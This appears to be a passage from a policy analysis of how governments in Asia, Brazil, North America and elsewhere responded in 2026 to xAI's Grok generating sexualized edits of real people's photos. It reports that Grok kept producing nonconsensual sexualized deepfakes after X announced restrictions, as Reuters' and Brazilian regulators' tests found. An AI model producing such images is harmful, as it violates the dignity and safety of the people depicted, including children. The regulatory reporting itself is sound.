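| Access returned | About 1 February | 23 January | 21 January |
| What X or xAI offered | A written plan of safeguards | Confirmation that safeguards were in place | A promise to end "content manipulation" |
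| What the government kept | The option to block Grok again | Continuous monitoring | Close monitoring |

In *Grok*, a commentary for a Singapore research institute, Trajano (2026) argues that religious conservatism does not explain the blocks, because other religious societies did not react this way and these three governments already had the legal tools and the habit of blocking websites. Indonesia's figures support the second point. The ministry blocked more than 2.7 million items in 2025, about three-quarters of them related to online gambling, according to The Star's *Indonesia maintains block on AI chatbot Grok pending compliance* (2026). Blocking one chatbot was a small step by comparison. Morality still played some part, since Indonesia also cited its strict laws against pornography.

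### What the blocks achieved

All three governments left X itself online, which limited what the blocks could do. Internet providers can block Grok's website but can't easily block its posts on X, because X's encryption hides which posts a customer is reading. To block those posts, a government has to block all of X or get X's help.

People can also get around a block, for instance by routing their traffic through another country, and Trajano warns that bans may push users towards less regulated tools. Like a geoblock, a national block doesn't stop users abroad from altering pictures of the country's residents.

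The blocks were more useful as leverage. Malaysian officials met representatives of X on 21 January and lifted the restriction two days later. The MCMC said in a statement quoted by Bernama, the Malaysian news agency, that X had "confirmed that the required security measures have been implemented". But The Sun Malaysia points out that the regulator did not say what the measures were, so outsiders could not check whether Malaysia had obtained anything beyond what X had announced worldwide.

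Malaysia had also announced on 13 January that it would take X and xAI to court. The Star's *MCMC to take legal action against X over explicit AI photos* (2026) reports that the MCMC had appointed lawyers and said proceedings would begin "shortly". No judgment appears to have followed. The threat may have helped bring X to the meeting, but a court ruling would have clarified what Malaysian law required of other companies.

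The Philippines' cybercrime centre reported the broadest promise, saying xAI had told it that Grok would "no longer use any content manipulation", according to Interaksyon's *Philippines to restore access to Grok after developer commits to safety fixes* (2026). Taken literally, that means Grok would stop editing photos altogether, whereas X had publicly promised only to stop certain edits. Either xAI offered the Philippines much more than it offered anyone else, or the centre summarised the offer loosely. If xAI did make the promise, it did not keep it everywhere, because Reuters' reporters were still getting sexualized edits of their photos a week later.

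The country's technology department gave a technical assessment by several agencies as a second reason for lifting the block, as Darang (2026) describes in *Philippines lifts ban on xAI's Grok after corrective actions*. An official assessment is better evidence than a promise, but it is hard to know how much better without the test results.

Indonesia kept its block on Grok the longest. X sent the minister a letter promising stronger technical protections, limits on some features, stricter enforcement of its rules and a procedure for handling incidents. Sabar called the letter "a basis for evaluation, not the end of supervision", according to ANTARA's *Indonesia allows Grok AI reopening under strict conditions*. He said the ministry could block Grok again and would verify each measure, which made this the most careful of the three settlements, at least on paper.

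### India's threat to X's legal protection

India's IT ministry sent X a formal notice dated 2 January, before any government had blocked Grok. Under Section 79 of India's Information Technology Act, platforms are generally not liable for what their users post if they meet certain conditions. The ministry warned X that it could lose this protection if it kept failing to comply.

If X lost this protection, which resembles Section 230 in the United States, people shown in fake pictures could try to hold it liable, and prosecutors could try to do the same under India's obscenity and child protection laws. X's officers could also face criminal penalties. The threat is serious because X has many users in India, but a court would probably have to decide in a specific case whether X had lost the protection.

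LiveLaw's *Union Govt Writes To X Corp Over Alleged Misuse Of 'Grok' AI* (2026) describes what the ministry ordered X to do:

- review Grok's technical design and oversight, including how it handles requests and images;
- remove unlawful material already on the platform without delay;
- suspend or close the accounts of offenders;
- report within 72 hours on what it had done.

The ministry later extended the deadline to the afternoon of 7 January. X replied that it took the matter seriously, would obey Indian law, had blocked the content the government had flagged and would act against people who asked Grok for such images. Officials were not satisfied, because X had said little about how it would change Grok, and the ministry sent a second notice, according to Outlook Business' *Grok Content Concerns*. X had given Malaysia a similar answer that week, offering to deal with users and images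 when the regulator wanted to hear about Grok itself.

On 11 January, Indian government sources told the news agency PTI that X had accepted its mistake, blocked about 3,500 pieces of content and deleted more than 600 accounts. ThePrint published the report as *X 'accepts its mistake', assures it will comply with Indian laws* (2026). Such an admission would be striking, because X was blaming users elsewhere. But the officials were anonymous and had an interest in showing that their notice had worked, and X may have used milder words.

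The 3,500 figure is also small, about one for every 860 of the three million sexualized images that the Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated. Most of those images presumably had no connection with India, and many would not have broken Indian law, so X may have removed most of what it had to. Still, removing 3,500 pictures could do little about a tool that was posting more than that every hour.

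India did not settle whether X was entitled to its protection under Section 79. The section covers information that comes from third parties, so, as with Section 230, it is unclear whether it covers pictures made by Grok. Outlook India's *Generative AI safe harbour status dependent on function* reports that a minister, Jitin Prasada, told parliament later in 2026 that the legal status of a generative AI system depends on what it does in each case. That position is sensible, but it does not resolve Grok's case.

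India also amended its IT rules in 2026. Platforms must now use technical measures to prevent the spread of unlawful AI-made content, instead of only removing what people report. The change may matter more than X's apology, because it applies to every platform and does not depend on X keeping its word.

Sinha (2026) seems right to call India's approach cautious in the title *India Cautiously Locks Horns with X Over Grok 'Undressing' Controversy*. The ministry used fierce language and set short deadlines, but it did not block Grok, and it gave X a second chance when the company's first answer was poor.

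### Brazil's tests and orders

In Brazil, members of parliament and a consumer group called for the government to suspend Grok. Instead, on 20 January, the day of Altman's remark, the federal prosecutors (MPF), the national consumer secretariat (Senacon) and the data protection agency (ANPD) sent X's Brazilian company a joint recommendation on what to fix.

They wanted X to stop Grok immediately from making sexualized pictures, videos or audio of children, or of identifiable adults who had not agreed. This applied to every version of Grok, not just its public account on X. They also asked X to:

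- set up a way, within 30 days, to find and delete such material already on the platform;
- suspend the accounts responsible and report on this every month;
- give people an effective way to complain when someone misuses their image;
- write a formal assessment of the risks to people whose photos Grok edits.

Brazil gave X until 27 January to confirm that it had done the first of these and to present a timetable for the others. X had to stop making new fake sexual pictures at once and had 30 days to deal with old ones. The Herald says Brazil gave xAI 30 days to prevent the spread of fake sexual content, which makes the demand sound more lenient than it was.

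Brazilian authorities doubted that a 2014 law could protect X from liability for Grok's pictures. The law made platforms liable for users' posts only if they disobeyed a court order to remove them. The authorities reasoned that a picture from Grok results from both a user's request and X's own tool, so X is a co-author and not just an intermediary. Plaintiffs in the United States could make much the same argument about Section 230.

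If their first argument failed, the authorities could rely on a recent ruling by Brazil's Supreme Court. It held part of the 2014 rule unconstitutional and said platforms must take care to prevent the mass circulation of content involving especially serious crimes, including those against women and children. A platform that systematically fails to do this can be liable without a court order. This may explain the monthly reports, which X would have to use to show that its failures were not systematic.

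The data protection agency had tested the measures X announced in January and found them insufficient. TRT World's *Brazil orders X to block Grok's sexualised deepfakes immediately* reports that X then told the authorities it had removed thousands of posts and suspended hundreds of accounts, but that they checked again and found Grok could still make sexualized deepfakes. The authorities have not said how many requests they tried or how often Grok complied, but their result agrees with the Reuters test from late January, which makes it more credible.

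On 11 February the authorities moved from recommendations to orders. The data protection agency and the consumer secretariat told X to stop the images immediately and to document within five business days that its changes worked. The prosecutors required the monthly reports. Digital Policy Alert's *National Data Protection Authority, Federal Public Prosecutor's Office, and National Consumer Secretariat* (2026) says that X had supplied no evidence or technical documentation for its earlier claims and risked fines and court action if it disobeyed.

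All three authorities kept their investigations open after the order. In late November, Jornal de Brasília's *Brasil cobra plataformas para barrar criação de imagens de violência sexual infantil* (2026) reported that Brazil's data protection agency, justice ministry and federal police were checking platforms' safeguards. They were responding to a rise in reports of child sexual exploitation, so the effort was broader than the Grok case.

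### Canada, Australia and Japan

Canada's privacy commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, was already investigating X when the scandal began. On 15 January he widened the investigation to cover xAI and the fake intimate images. By June he had seen no evidence that xAI's new limits worked.

According to Hendrix and Jahangir, the Canadian government ruled out a ban on X and pointed to a bill that would make it a crime to share a fake intimate image without consent. As they describe it, the bill is narrower than the new British offences because it covers sharing such an image but not asking an AI to make one.

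Australia's online safety regulator was assessing complaints about pictures of adults under its image-based abuse scheme. Japan's government questioned X and said it would consider every option to prevent inappropriate images. Neither country had announced a result when Reuters compiled its list of official responses in early February.

### California and the other states

On 14 January, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, called on the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to investigate xAI. Newsom blamed the images on the company's "decision to create and host a breeding ground for predators". Bonta announced an investigation the same day and sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter on 16 January.

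The timing of Bonta's cease-and-desist letter suggests that he did not think X's restrictions of 14 January had solved the problem. Such a letter warns a company that the state may sue, but the company can refuse its demands without defying a court. Whatever xAI did in response, Grok was still failing Reuters' tests in late January.

On 23 January, 35 attorneys general sent a joint letter, which had no more legal force than Bonta's. Virginia and Oregon sued in November.

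States have also begun to legislate, and in July xAI sued Minnesota over its law against AI nudification. Magalhães (2026) says in the headline, *IA de Elon Musk processa estado dos EUA para continuar gerando nudes*, that xAI sued so it could keep generating nudes. That is one possible motive, but a company could also object because it thinks the law's wording covers legal pictures or general-purpose tools. Either way, the lawsuit is awkward for a company that says it wants courts to punish people who misuse Grok.

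### Federal law in the United States

In May 2025, the Take It Down Act made it a federal crime to knowingly publish certain intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-made ones. Senator Ted Cruz, a sponsor of the Act, wrote in January 2026 that the Grok images were "a clear violation of my legislation". This was too sweeping, since the Act may well not cover bikini pictures.

The part of the Act aimed at platforms did not take effect until 19 May 2026. It requires platforms that host users' content to let people report such images, to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request, and to make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces these requirements.

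The removal duty would have helped some people in January, possibly including the student who reported altered pictures of herself to X and never got an answer, though her pictures may not have been explicit enough to qualify. But the person in the picture has to find it and ask for its removal, so the Act does nothing to stop Grok from making the picture and little for someone who does not know it exists. The nude pictures of celebrities that WIRED found on Grok's website in June do not prove that xAI broke this duty, because the 48 hours start only when somebody requests removal.

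The DEFIANCE Act would give victims the right to sue people who make or share sexual deepfakes of them. The Senate passed it on 13 January 2026, during the scandal. The Senate had also passed an earlier version in 2024, but it expired because the House of Representatives never voted on it. The 2026 bill will also expire unless the House passes it before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

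On 9 January three Democratic US senators asked the heads of Apple and Google to enforce app store rules that appeared to ban what Grok was doing. Removing the app might have been quicker than any law and would have taken customers from xAI in every country at once, but Grok was climbing the stores' rankings that month.

### Which measures changed Grok

It is impossible to say which government caused the restrictions of 14 January. India, Malaysia, Indonesia, the European Commission and Ofcom had all acted in the previous twelve days, and X was also getting terrible publicity. The promise to obey local law in "jurisdictions where it's illegal" suggests that legal pressure mattered, but it doesn't show which country's pressure did.

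X introduced the first paywall on 9 January, before any country blocked Grok, so notices and bad publicity were enough to bring it about. The blocks may have contributed to the stricter rules that followed five days later. After that, they gave governments less leverage, because a government that has already cut off a service can only threaten to keep it off. While a block lasts, the country's own citizens also lose the harmless uses of Grok.

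Brazil's method looks the most promising of those tried outside Europe because the authorities checked X's claims before accepting them. Within about five weeks of the first complaints, they had tested Grok, told X publicly that its fixes had failed, and demanded regular evidence. They had not proved a violation in court, and they published too little for anyone to repeat their tests.
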